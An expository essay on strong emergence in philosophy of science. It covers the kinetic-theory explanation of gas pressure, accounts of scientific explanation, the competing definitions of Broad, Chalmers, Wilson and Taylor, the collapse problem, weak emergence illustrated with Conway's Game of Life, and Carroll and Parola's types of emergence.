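# Strong emergence and the argument that it cannot feature in scientific explanation

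## Parts, wholes and scientific explanation

Emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts in which the whole has properties that the parts lack. Temperature, wetness and life are common examples, since no single molecule is warm, wet or alive. The English writer G. H. Lewes gave the word this philosophical use in 1875, and people now apply it to ant colonies, traffic jams, economies and conscious minds. Most of these uses allow the parts to explain the whole. A scientist who calls a traffic jam emergent, for example, usually expects the movements of the cars to explain it. A property of a whole is strongly emergent if no facts about the parts, known or unknown, explain why the whole has it. Some philosophers think consciousness is like this. Critics argue that such a property could not feature in a scientific explanation.

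### Micro-states and macro-states

A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. The *micro-state* of the gas is a complete description of its parts at one time, giving the type, position and velocity of each molecule. The *macro-state* describes the gas as a whole, by its volume, temperature and pressure.

Whether a description is micro or macro depends on the inquiry. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a cell, which is the whole for someone studying its molecules and a part for someone studying the organism. The word "complete" also needs a restriction, which Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, credit to Kurt Grelling. Suppose the properties of hydrogen include "forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen". Then water's liquidity follows immediately from the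 properties of its parts, and similar reasoning would rule out emergent properties in any whole. A micro-state must therefore exclude properties of the parts that refer to the whole. It can include a molecule's mass and velocity, but not its tendency to produce a certain pressure together with 6 × 10²³ others.

Pressure is force divided by the area on which the force acts, and a short calculation connects it with the molecules. The version in *Kinetic Theory of Gases*, a set of teaching notes, uses a cube with edges of length L and pretends that a third of the N molecules move straight back and forth between each pair of opposite walls, all at speed v. A molecule of mass m that bounces off a wall reverses its motion, so its momentum changes by 2mv. It comes back to the same wall after a time 2L/v. The average force it exerts is therefore 2mv divided by 2L/v, or mv²/L. Multiply by the N/3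 molecules that strike this wall, divide by the wall's area L², and write V for the volume L³:

PV = (1/3)Nmv²

A more careful treatment lets the molecules move in all directions at different speeds and replaces v² with the average of the squared speeds, but the result has the same form. Mendoza (1961) remarks in *A sketch for a history of the kinetic theory of gases* that the elementary calculation needs only one assumption about the source of pressure, which is that molecules produce it by hitting the walls.

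The formula leaves out almost everything in the micro-state. The pressure stays the same if two molecules swap velocities or if all the velocities are reversed. This is *coarse-graining*, a map that sends many micro-states to one macro-state by discarding detail. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) likens it to lossy data compression, which shrinks a file by throwing some of the data away.

Most ways of discarding information about a system leave nothing useful. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (Carroll and Parola, 2024) gives a condition for the useful ones. In the simplest kind of emergence it describes, two ways of predicting the system's future must agree, at least approximately. For example, when a gas expands to twice its volume at a constant temperature, one could find the final pressure by following every molecule through the expansion. One could also start from the initial pressure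 and apply the gas law, which predicts that the pressure halves. Both methods give the same answer, so anyone who cares only about pressure can ignore the individual molecules.

The pressure *supervenes* on the micro-state, which means that no difference in pressure is possible without some difference in the micro-state, but gases with different micro-states can have the same pressure. Some authors take "possible" to mean possible under the actual laws of nature, and others take it to mean possible in any circumstances at all. On either reading, supervenience is only a pattern of variation. It guarantees that two gases with identical molecules in identical motion have the same pressure, but it does not explain why they do. The explanation comes from the calculation with the cube.

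That calculation used averages. Nobody could follow each molecule and each collision, but a derivation that did so would still count as a deduction in principle. A fact is *deducible in principle* if a reasoner with complete information and unlimited time and memory could derive it. The British philosopher C. D. Broad, who wrote the classic defence of emergence in 1925, imagined such a reasoner. Vintiadis, in *Emergence*, describes his "mathematical archangel", who knows everything about the structure and working of the physical world and can perform any calculation. The size of the gas would not stop the archangel, so if it failed to derive some property of a whole, the reason would be something other than human limits.

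### Dependence and autonomy

Philosophers who disagree about much else agree that emergent properties depend on the parts of the whole but are also autonomous, or in some way independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends for its existence on the matter that composes it, although a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. Emergence therefore differs both from extreme forms of dualism, which hold that a mind, for example, needs no physical basis, and from reductionism, which holds that the whole has no independence from its parts.

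The two marks of emergence, that a whole depends on its parts and that it is autonomous from them, seem contradictory. If the parts determine everything about the whole, it is hard to see how the whole could be independent of them. Bedau compares the combination to seeing one thing as both transparent and opaque. The contradiction can be avoided if the whole depends on its parts in one respect and is autonomous in another, and most of the disagreement is over the respect in which it is autonomous.

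The pressure of a gas is autonomous from its molecules in two ways. A single molecule in flight cannot have pressure, so the property belongs to the whole. The pressure also does not require the particular micro-state that produces it, because an enormous number of others would produce the same pressure. Neither kind of autonomy prevents us from explaining the pressure by the molecules. Bedau calls a property that only wholes can have "nominally" emergent, and notes that even the shape of a circle qualifies, because its points have no shape. Yet anyone who learns that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can derive that the figure is a circle. Properties that we can predict and explain from the components are called *resultant*, and gas pressure is one of them.

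Strong emergence requires more, though definitions differ. Some add new causal powers, but the autonomy that matters here is the lack of an *explanatory link*, meaning a derivation, mechanism or other reason that shows why a system with this micro-state has this macro-state. The gas has such a link, whereas a strongly emergent property would depend on its parts just as reliably without one.

### Four accounts of scientific explanation

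Philosophers of science have never settled what an explanation is. Four of their accounts matter for the argument about strong emergence.

Hempel and Oppenheim treated an explanation as an argument in which a statement of the fact to be explained follows logically from true premises. The premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and they must include general laws essential to the argument. For the gas, the premises are the laws of mechanics, some assumptions about the positions and speeds of the molecules, and what Hempel and Oppenheim call macro-micro principles, which connect pressure, temperature and volume with molecular quantities. The principle for pressure requires almost nothing beyond mechanics, since pressure is defined as force per area and mechanics already covers forces. Where no such definition is available, as perhaps with pain, a basic law would have to make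 the connection. Broad called such laws trans-ordinal, and their status is one of the main points in dispute.

Other philosophers understand explanation in terms of causes. On the interventionist account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) presents it, one quantity causes another if some possible manipulation of the first would change the second, or its probability, solely by changing the first. An explanation cites such causes and so answers questions about what would have happened had things been different. The formula for the gas implies, for example, that doubling every molecule's speed would quadruple the pressure, and that halving the volume without changing the speeds would double it. Painting the box another colour would not change the pressure, so the colour has no place in the explanation. On this account, a reliable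 pattern of change under manipulation may be enough for an explanation, even if no one can describe what lies between the cause and its effect.

For mechanists, explaining what a system does means showing how its parts, organised as they are, produce the behaviour step by step. Their favourite examples come from biology, such as the opening and closing of channels in a cell membrane that lets a nerve cell fire. In the gas, the steps are simple. A molecule crosses the box, strikes the wall, pushes it, rebounds and returns. It is debatable whether this counts as a mechanism, because the parts of a gas have very little organisation. There is also a question of how much detail to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* observes that even a record of every molecular path would omit the relevant fact that many other paths would have led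 to the same final pressure.

The last account comes from the philosopher Michael Friedman (1974), who argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. His main example was the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as molecules in motion. He wrote that if the theory had yielded only the law relating pressure, volume and temperature, it would have replaced one brute fact with another. But the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics also yields the rate at which gases diffuse and, within limits, the amount of heat needed to warm them, so people have to accept one fact instead of three. The laws of mechanics also cover planets and falling stones, which reduces the number of independent facts further.

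### Prediction, derivation and explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ mainly in timing, since we explain what we already know has happened and predict what has not happened yet. Much later work on explanation starts from cases where we have one without the other. We can make a good prediction of a storm from a falling barometer reading, but, as Friedman says of such cases, the prediction does not help anyone understand why the storm came.

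Deriving a fact does not necessarily explain it either. In a well-known example, the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics together imply the length of the shadow, and they explain it. One can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. The logic is equally good, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, one can use the formula for the gas to calculate the average of the molecules' squared speeds from the pressure, the volume and the mass of the molecules. This is useful, but it does not explain why the molecules move as fast as they do.

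Derivation may also be unnecessary for explanation. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined someone saying that he hit a desk with his knee and caused an inkwell to spill. This seems to explain the spill, although it contains no law and no argument. Hempel answered that by saying "caused", the speaker tacitly asserts a law connecting such knocks with such spills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether that reply works.

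These cases matter for claims about emergence because many authors define emergent properties as unpredictable or underivable. A property that nobody could have predicted may still have an explanation. And a derivation from the parts explains a property only if it shows why the whole has it. The calculation with the cube does this, but the backward flagpole derivation does not.

### Unknown and absent explanations

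Before the kinetic theory, nobody could say why squeezing a gas raises its pressure, but an explanation existed and physicists later found it. A *brute fact*, by contrast, has no explanation. A fact that has not yet been explained can look the same as a brute fact, since in both cases people have searched for an explanation and found none. Carroll and Parola make this point about derivations, writing that it is hard to be precise about when one is impossible because "maybe it simply hasn't been derived yet".

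Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence is never more than a gap in current theory. They defined a property as emergent only relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts and a list of the parts' attributes, so it may stop being emergent when the theory improves. In one of their examples, Mendeleev used the periodic pattern of the known elements in 1871 to predict an undiscovered element and several of its properties. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886. This counted against the emergentists' claim that nobody could predict the properties of a new substance before observing it.

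The history gives reason not to declare too early that no explanation exists, but it does not show that every fact has one. Mendeleev made predictions by extending a pattern among known elements, whereas the question about strong emergence is whether an explanation exists at all. Explanations also have to stop somewhere. As Friedman notes, the behaviour of the fundamental particles may simply be a brute fact, and it could still explain other things. Brute facts therefore have a place in science, but strong emergence is unusual because it would place them between the parts of a complicated system and the system as a whole.

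A strongly emergent macro-state would depend on a micro-state with no explanatory link between them, even in principle. Could such a macro-state, or its dependence on the parts, feature in a scientific explanation, or does scientific explanation require such a link?

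## What strong emergence means

Whether strong emergence can feature in a scientific explanation depends on what strong emergence is. Philosophers have defined it in terms of deduction, causal powers and explanation. These definitions overlap but do not pick out exactly the same properties.

### Four definitions

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, asked why some things behave so differently from others, as living bodies do from stones, or silver chloride from table salt. Some vitalists held that a living body contains an extra ingredient, an "entelechy", that stones lack. Mechanists held that the body's behaviour follows from its parts, as a clock's does. Someone who has never seen a clock can work out what it will do from how its springs and wheels are arranged and how springs and wheels behave elsewhere. Broad described a position between the two, in which a living body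 might contain only ordinary chemical substances and still behave in ways that nobody could work out from them.

His definition concerns a whole made of parts A, B and C in a relation R. All wholes of this form share certain characteristic properties, and the parts can also occur in wholes of other forms. The properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in those other wholes.

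The mention of other wholes is essential because a prediction needs a rule for combining the parts, and people learn such rules by observing other wholes. Broad gives the example of two taps that fill a tank. We may know how much water each delivers alone, but it does not follow logically that together they deliver the sum. If they draw on the same pipe, each may deliver less. Even in mechanics, physicists learned by experiment that velocities of 3 and 4 miles an hour at right angles combine to give 5. If Broad had allowed only knowledge of the parts in isolation, the behaviour of a clock would have counted as emergent too.

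Broad's test concerns what a reasoner could know, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he meant it to mark a division in the world itself. The best-known modern definition has the same form. In *Strong and weak emergence*, Chalmers (2006) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a low-level domain but truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths in that domain. His earlier definition, in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), did not require the phenomenon to arise from the lower level, so a soul with no connection to any body would qualify.

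Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, a summary of her 2021 book, uses causal powers instead. A power, in her deliberately thin sense, is a contribution that a feature can make to bringing about an effect. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass, so its magnetism and its mass give it different powers. A feature of a whole is strongly emergent if it depends on a base feature that occurs at the same time and has at least one power that the base feature lacks. Dependence here means that the whole contains no new kind of substance and that, under the actual laws of nature, the emergent feature occurs when, and only when, some suitable base feature does. The base feature belongs to the whole arrangement of parts and not to any single part, so a power that comes just from putting many parts together does not count as new.

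The remaining definition comes from the philosopher Elanor Taylor, who proposed it in 2015 and defended it again in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* (2022). Suppose that, by natural necessity, the whole has property p whenever certain components stand in a certain relation. On her account, p is emergent if and only if no explanation of that regularity is available. Taylor thinks philosophers should give up strong emergence and offers this notion as a replacement, but it is the definition closest to the idea of a missing explanatory link.

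### Cases on which the definitions disagree

Suppose the atoms in a living body obeyed a law of motion that applied nowhere else, and breathing resulted from this law. Broad thought this possible, and he would have called breathing emergent, because no study of non-living things would reveal the law. But breathing is a movement, so anyone who knew the position of every atom in the chest at every moment could deduce that the chest was rising and falling. Because this truth would follow from low-level truths, breathing would not count as strongly emergent under Chalmers's definition, read literally. Chalmers saw the difficulty and described an intermediate but still "radical" emergence, in which high-level facts follow from the complete history of the particles but not from the low-level laws and the starting conditions.

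Chalmers's and Wilson's definitions differ on whether a quality with no effects can be strongly emergent. If some brain states came with an experience that had no effects, and nobody could deduce the experience from the brain, it would be strongly emergent for Chalmers but not for Wilson, because it would have no powers. Wilson doubts that experiences are like this, arguing that a difference in how an experience feels makes a causal difference. But her definition would exclude such a quality even if one existed.

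*Lonergan's Oddly Strong Theory of Emergence* (Miller, 2023) describes a case, drawn from the philosopher Bernard Lonergan's 1957 account of emergence, in which the powers are new but deduction succeeds. Lonergan thought that each science defines its properties by their roles in its own laws, as physics does with mass and chemistry with atomic number. When hydrogen burns to form water, trillions of subatomic events occur, and on Miller's reading an unlimited reasoner could deduce the chemistry from them. The chemistry is therefore not strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition. But physics gives only probabilities for those events, so their combined outcome looks like a coincidence, whereas chemistry explains it with a simple reaction that involves no probabilities. Miller concludes that the earlier chemical state explains the later one better than the physical state does, and so is the better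 candidate for its cause. Chemical features would then have new powers, as Wilson requires.

Both halves of Miller's case are open to doubt. He argues that the chemical features are deducible from the physical events because they supervene on them, but supervenience does not guarantee that anyone could make the deduction. Lonergan himself wrote that logic alone provides no passage between the two sets of terms. Wilson could reply that the arrangement of particles already has the power to produce water, however complicated the physical account. Still, the definitions do not rule out a power that is both new and deducible. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, notes that a whole might have a power its base lacks even though someone who knew everything about the base could deduce that the whole would have it. Wilson would call this strong emergence, but Broad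 would not.

Wilson also argues against using deducibility as the test. In a passage that Fritzman quotes from her book, she argues that some ordinary physical behaviour is impossible to predict even with the resources of the entire universe, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow so quickly. This is a good objection to defining emergence by what physically possible reasoners could predict, but it is weaker against Broad, whose mathematical archangel would know the starting conditions exactly. A limit in mathematics itself would be a more serious problem. If some truth about a whole followed from the micro-state but no step-by-step procedure could derive it, deduction would fail even though the whole had no new power.

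Unlike the others, Taylor's definition uses the word "available". Fritzman takes this to mean that a property stops being emergent once someone finds the explanation. Gas pressure would then have been emergent until physicists developed the kinetic theory. Taylor allows that some explanations may be unavailable for deeper reasons, such as there being no causal connection to describe, but her definition does not require this.

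### Three meanings of "no explanatory link"

The claim that there is no explanatory link between a micro-state and a macro-state could mean that the two are not regularly connected, that they are regularly connected but nothing explains why, or that nobody has yet found the explanation.

Without a regular connection between a crystal's micro-state and its colour, two crystals with identical micro-states could differ as wholes, one white and the other blue. The colour would not supervene on the micro-state, so it would not depend on the parts in the way that every account of emergence requires. A connection that involves chance can still be regular, though looser. If the micro-state fixed a 70% probability of white, that probability would still depend on the parts.

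Defenders of strong emergence accept that the connection between parts and whole is regular. Broad wrote that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, meaning that whenever the two elements combine in the right proportions and structure, the result has those properties, and nothing else has them. But he thought this law might not follow from any more general one. As far as he knew, chemists could not derive it by filling in values in a law that covered all compounds, or by combining a law about silver compounds with a law about chlorine compounds, and could discover it only by studying silver chloride. He called such a law "unique and ultimate".

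Chalmers makes a similar claim about consciousness. In the actual world, duplicating a person's brain state would also duplicate their conscious state, but the law that guarantees this would be basic and would not follow from physics. A world with different laws could contain the same brain without the experience. Wilson thinks the connection might hold in every possible world. Even if it does, that necessity would not explain why the connection holds.

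If "no link" means only that nobody has found one, the claim is about the state of knowledge. Broad admitted that any apparently emergent law about physical behaviour might reflect imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure or a lack of mathematical skill, so his examples from chemistry were provisional. If chemists later derived the properties of silver chloride, that would show that he had picked a bad example, not that his definition was incoherent.

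In its serious form, strong emergence is the claim that a regular connection exists between lower-level and higher-level properties and that nothing explains it. In the world Broad described, silver and chlorine behave as reliably as anything else, and the only oddity is one more basic law than people expected. Critics sometimes call strong emergence magical, and Chalmers used the same word in notes from 1990 for properties that do not follow from lower-level ones, but the word would better suit a world in which identical crystals came out in different colours.

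### The collapse problem

Even this version faces an objection that seems to remove strong emergence by a trick of bookkeeping. Table salt dissolves in water. Suppose, with Broad, that nobody could deduce this from complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine apart from each other. Taylor points out that sodium has a disposition to form a soluble compound when it combines with chlorine. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a thing can have one without showing it, as a glass is fragile while it stands on a shelf. A lump of sodium in a sealed jar therefore has this disposition already. If complete knowledge of sodium includes its dispositions, the deduction is short:

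1. When sodium combines with chlorine, it forms a compound that dissolves in water.
2. This substance consists of sodium combined with chlorine.
3. Therefore, this substance dissolves in water.

The solubility of salt is then deducible from the parts, so it is not emergent by Broad's test. The same reasoning applies to any proposed case. If parts A and B in relation R always yield a whole with property p, then A has the disposition to yield p when it stands in R to B. Adding that disposition to the description of A makes p deducible. Taylor calls this the collapse problem, because the supposedly emergent property collapses into its base. If emergence depends on what we choose to list among the properties of the parts, it looks arbitrary.

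Wilson's definition faces an objection about powers. Suppose that thirst strongly emerges from a brain state and has the power to make a person reach for a glass of water. The brain state guarantees the thirst, and the thirst causes the reaching, so the brain state seems to have the power to cause the reaching too. In that case, the thirst has no power that the brain state lacks.

Broad anticipated the collapse argument. He wrote that one could credit each element with innumerable "latent" properties, each of which appears only in the presence of a particular other element, or one could restrict the word "property" to what an element does by itself and say that no general law describes how elements combine. He thought the choice mattered little, because either way nobody could predict how a new compound would behave. His answer exposes a weakness in the argument. Sodium's disposition to form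 a soluble compound does not follow from its mass, its melting point or anything else on the original list. The argument therefore replaces a law that the archangel could not derive with a disposition that he could not derive either.

### Emergence relative to a theory

Hempel and Oppenheim define emergence relative to a theory and a list of the parts' attributes, so their definition already allows the verdict to change in this way. The solubility of salt is emergent relative to the chemistry of Broad's time and a list of only the masses, colours and melting points of sodium and chlorine. It stops being emergent if someone adds sodium's disposition to the list, or finds a better theory without changing the list. On this view the two verdicts do not conflict, because they are relative to different theories or lists.

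Whether a property is strongly emergent must not depend in this way on the theory people hold at the time. One could try to define strong emergence by the true and complete theory of nature instead, but that theory would include all the laws. If it is a basic law that sodium and chlorine form a soluble compound, the archangel could deduce the solubility of salt from that law. The solubility would then again fail to count as emergent, this time because of the laws rather than the dispositions. Broad's definition avoids this by admitting only laws of combination that people could learn from other wholes. Chalmers avoids it by separating the laws of physics from the further laws that would connect physics with consciousness. A defender of strong emergence therefore has to justify a limit on the laws as well as a limit on the properties of the parts.

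### Restricting the base

One could ban dispositions from the description of the parts. Taylor objects that this looks like a device to protect one favoured example, and that other versions of the collapse problem use properties that are not dispositions. The ban would also remove too much. Miller explains that mass in Newton's mechanics is defined only by its role in equations that connect it with force and acceleration. If this makes mass a disposition to resist acceleration, the ban excludes it, and the archangel could no longer derive even the pressure of a gas.

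Grelling's example suggested a narrower restriction, which excludes only properties of the parts that refer to the whole. Taylor demands that any such rule have a motivation other than saving emergence, and this one does. People need it even to explain the pressure of a gas, which nobody considers strongly emergent, because without it the calculation with the cube would add nothing. The rule's borders are unclear, since even an electron's charge is partly a matter of what happens when another charge is nearby. Its support also comes from what people want when they ask for an explanation, so it is more useful to someone who defines emergence by explanation than to someone who defines it by powers.

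Fritzman considers another way to exclude the disposition from the base. The capacity to form salt might belong to sodium and chlorine jointly but to neither alone. Similarly, Whitehead and Russell wrote *Principia Mathematica* together, but it does not follow that either of them wrote it. A joint capacity would block the deduction from sodium alone, but it does not help Wilson, whose base is the whole arrangement of parts, which can have joint properties.

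Fritzman's main reply is that the deduction is physically impossible. Sodium and chlorine do not always combine one to one. In 2013, researchers predicted that other compounds would be stable at pressures between 20 and 200 gigapascals (roughly 200,000 to 2 million times atmospheric pressure), and they made two, NaCl₃ and Na₃Cl, by squeezing salt with extra sodium or chlorine between diamonds. Complete knowledge of sodium would include how it behaves at every pressure, with every other substance and under every other possible condition. Fritzman argues that this would require more information than the universe contains and more time than has passed since the universe began, and he concludes that strong emergence is everywhere.

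Fritzman's argument is flawed because it relies on the limits that the universe places on physical reasoners, and Broad invented the archangel to remove such limits. Fritzman rejects this objection, but if "in principle" means "with the resources of the actual universe", a property can be strongly emergent merely because a calculation is too long. His discussion of chemistry is more useful than his conclusion because it shows how many separate dispositions sodium would need if each stood for a brute fact about one compound under one set of conditions.

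### Direct and indirect powers

In 2017, Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson defended the definition in terms of powers against the collapse problem. They accept that the brain state may in some sense have the power to make the person reach for the glass, but say it has this power only indirectly, as a precondition for the thirst, which has the power directly. They compare this to a chain of causes, in which each event is enough to bring about the next but later events are closer to the final effect.

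Taylor replies that the last cause in a chain is the most direct because it comes last. The brain state and the thirst exist at the same time, so something else must make one of them the more direct source, and Baysan and Wilson do not say what it is. They also suggest that the two powers operate in different circumstances, since the circumstances in which thirst acts include the thirst. But the brain state guarantees the thirst, so it never produces the reaching when the thirst is absent.

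The pressure of a gas depends on its molecules, and the pressure pushes a piston. Nobody wants to say that the pressure has its power directly and the molecules have theirs only as a precondition, because the molecules do the pushing by striking the piston. To distinguish the brain from the gas, a defender of strong emergence would have to show that nothing the neurons do by themselves accounts for the reaching, and the distinction between direct and indirect powers does not show this.

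A related proposal concerns dispositions. Salt needs only water to dissolve, whereas sodium must first combine with chlorine, so the two have different dispositions. Baysan and Wilson call sodium's disposition, the one in the base, merely "lightweight". Taylor agrees that the dispositions differ but replies that both lead to salt dissolving, so the lower level still has a power to produce that result. Baysan and Wilson also suggest that emergent properties belong to new objects, such as a conscious subject distinct from the parts of the body. This would separate the emergent property from its base but add a further class of objects.

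Their strongest suggestion ties powers to fundamental forces, or interactions. A magnet attracts a pin because of electromagnetism, not gravity. If some interaction appeared only in complicated wholes, the resulting powers would be new relative to the interactions already known to physics, even if the parts inherited those powers in some broader sense. This is a principled line that does not depend on a choice of list. Taylor objects that it is hard to tell powers apart, asking whether the power to dive is the same as the power to fall. He also objects that the new interaction accounts for all the novelty, so the definition of emergence adds nothing. Neither objection shows that the line is in the wrong place, and Taylor does not claim to have refuted the view. Whether any such interaction could exist without breaking causal closure is a question about physics.

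On this suggestion, emergence need not involve any gap in explanation, which Baysan and Wilson count as an advantage. A new interaction might obey a simple general law that let physicists derive its effects in wholes they had never seen. Because the explanatory link would be intact even though the powers were new, the suggestion does not address whether science can do without that link.

### Facts that would explain themselves

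Taylor's own solution is to require an explanation instead of a deduction. We want to know why sodium and chlorine, combined in the right way, always yield something soluble. Saying that sodium is disposed to yield something soluble with chlorine only restates that fact, and a fact cannot explain itself. The three-line deduction is valid, but it does not explain its conclusion, just as deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow does not explain the height. Putting the disposition in the base therefore does not make the property less emergent.

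A disposition can explain a single event. If someone asks why a glass broke at a light tap, "it was unusually fragile" is informative because it rules out other causes, such as a hidden hammer. But it doesn't explain why glasses of that kind break when people tap them, which is the kind of question at issue with salt.

A more serious objection comes from philosophers who think that dispositions are basic and that laws hold because of them. On their view, sodium's disposition is the reason for the regularity, not another name for it, so Taylor's principle does not apply. Friedman's idea that explanation reduces the number of independent facts helps answer this objection. An electron's charge, even if it is nothing more than a disposition, accounts for a huge range of behaviour in atoms, wires and lightning, whereas a disposition to form a soluble compound with chlorine accounts only for the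 solubility of that compound. Sodium would need another disposition for NaCl₃, another for Na₃Cl and so on, so there would be as many dispositions as regularities to explain, and just as many brute facts as before. Not everyone accepts Friedman's account, but on any account of explanation, a property that covers many cases differs from one added to cover a single case.

Taylor acknowledges a drawback of her solution. A property that is emergent in her sense may merely be one that people cannot yet explain, so its emergence does not show that anything in the world is independent of its parts. Dropping the word "available" gives a stronger claim, that the regularity has no explanation, even in principle, beyond restatements of itself. This claim avoids the collapse problem for the same reason that Taylor's does, and it concerns the world rather than the progress of research. It is also much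 harder to support. Failure to find an explanation is immediate evidence for the weaker claim, but it supports the stronger one only if there is some reason to think that an explanation would have been found if one existed.

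## Behaviour that follows from the parts but is hard to derive

Philosophers call a property of a whole *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts, but only by a derivation with an enormous number of steps. A strongly emergent property has no explanation. People may be unable to explain either kind, and both can surprise someone who knows the parts well, so it is easy to mistake weak emergence for strong.

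### Derivable, but only by simulation

Bedau introduced the term "weak emergence" in 1997. He defined a property of a whole system as weakly emergent if and only if someone could derive it from what he calls the system's micro facts, but only by simulation. The micro facts are the rules by which the parts affect one another, the state and location of every part at one time, and whatever enters or leaves the system. If the rules involve chance, the micro facts also include the outcome of each chance event.

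Simulation here means applying the rules to every part to get the system's next state, and repeating this until the property appears. Many derivations are shorter. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, compares a pendulum with a pinball machine. For an ideal pendulum, the formula x(t) = A cos(ωt) gives the bob's position at any time t from the size of the swing, A, and its angular frequency, ω, so nobody has to follow each swing. No such formula seems to exist for the ball in a pinball machine. Ordinary mechanics governs every bounce, but finding where the ball will be means following it from bounce to bounce.

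Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a formula for the ball's position in pinball, we would learn that the position had never been weakly emergent. A faster computer would make no difference, since it would go through the same steps in less time. Even Broad's archangel would have to go through those steps to derive a weakly emergent property, and no number of steps would let it derive a strongly emergent one. Bedau therefore treats weak and strong emergence as mutually exclusive, and he sees no role for strong emergence in current science.

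A simulation is also a better candidate for an explanation than deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow, because it follows the order in which the causes act. It shows step by step how the parts produce the behaviour, as mechanists require. It may still give people little understanding, since they would learn little from reading a record of a billion collisions.

### The Game of Life

The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Time moves in steps, and all the cells change together according to two rules:

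- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

These rules, together with the starting pattern, are the complete micro facts. Here is a pattern of five living cells, called a glider, over four steps:

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
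. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the cell at the top and the cell at the left end of the row of three die because each has only one living neighbour. The other three cells have two or three living neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours and come alive, one at the left of the second row and one below the middle of the row of three. Each later step also kills two cells and adds two. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

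The rules of Conway's Game of Life only specify whether each cell is on or off at the next step, but the glider travels across the grid. Its movement is easy to derive. Checking four steps shows that the glider has shifted one cell diagonally, so we know without simulating the rest that in an otherwise empty grid it will have moved a million cells diagonally after four million steps.

Another pattern of five cells, the R-pentomino, behaves very differently:

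```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

The R pentomino in Conway's Game of Life spreads out irregularly, throwing off gliders and leaving debris behind. Bedau asks whether it will grow for ever, and says that the only way to find out is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. The patterns left near the centre fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells and either never change or repeat. Six gliders have also escaped and will keep travelling outwards. The number of live cells, including those in the gliders, stays at 116 from then on.

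Bedau does not prove that no shorter derivation exists, so the R-pentomino may not meet his definition exactly. But it does show what a long derivation looks like. To explain why the growth stopped, one can trace every living cell back through 1,103 applications of two rules, and the rules explain every step.

He contrasts this with a game he calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell grows into an expanding square, and nobody needs to run the game to see this. The cells in both games are equally simple and affect only their neighbours. The games differ only in how much work it takes to find out what the cells will do together.

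### Two routes to the same prediction

A glider is a pattern that we can follow without keeping track of its cells. The condition that Carroll and Parola set for useful coarse-graining, that two ways of predicting the future must agree, gives a precise test for such patterns. Suppose that a micro-state *a* changes into E(*a*) after some time, and that a coarse-graining Φ turns each micro-state into a macro-state. Let F be a rule that predicts how macro-states change over the same time. The macro description emerges from the micro description if

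Φ(E(*a*)) = F(Φ(*a*))

at least approximately, for the micro-states to which the macro description applies. On the left, we let the parts evolve and then discard the detail. On the right, we discard the detail first and then apply the macro rule.

For the glider, the macro-state is its position and direction, and the macro rule moves it one cell diagonally every four steps. Both routes give the same answer. Suppose we record only the number of living cells. The glider and the R-pentomino both start with five, so any rule that predicts the next number from the present one must give the same prediction for both. But after one step the glider still has five and the R-pentomino has six. Counting cells therefore fails the test, even though it is a clear way to summarise the grid.

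Carroll and Parola distinguish four types of emergence:

| Type | How the macro description relates to the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | It passes the test, and the micro description need not divide the system into parts | The classical motion of a heavy object, from its quantum wave function |
| 1, local | It passes the test, and each thing it describes consists of a particular local group of parts | The orbit of the Earth, from the motion of its centre of mass |
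| 2, nonlocal | It passes the test, but some of the things it describes are spread out, or seem to interact at a distance | A treaty that affects how countries behave |
| 3, augmented | It includes new variables that the micro-state does not fix | Theories on which consciousness is something over and above the brain's physical state |

They divide Type 1 further by how long a description the coarse-graining needs. A short formula gives the centre of mass of any collection of particles, whereas the definition of a glider is little more than a list of the cell patterns that count as one. They suggest that people tend to find emergent behaviour surprising when the coarse-graining has no short formula, which is a fact about the system rather than about people's reactions.

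In Types 0, 1 and 2, each micro-state corresponds to one macro-state, and one could find the future macro-state by following the parts. In Type 3, the same micro-state can correspond to several macro-states, because the new variables can differ while the parts stay the same. Those variables affect the parts only in certain large systems, so experiments on a few particles would not reveal them. Only Type 3 resembles strong emergence, because even complete knowledge of the particles and of the laws found in small experiments would not be enough to predict what happens.

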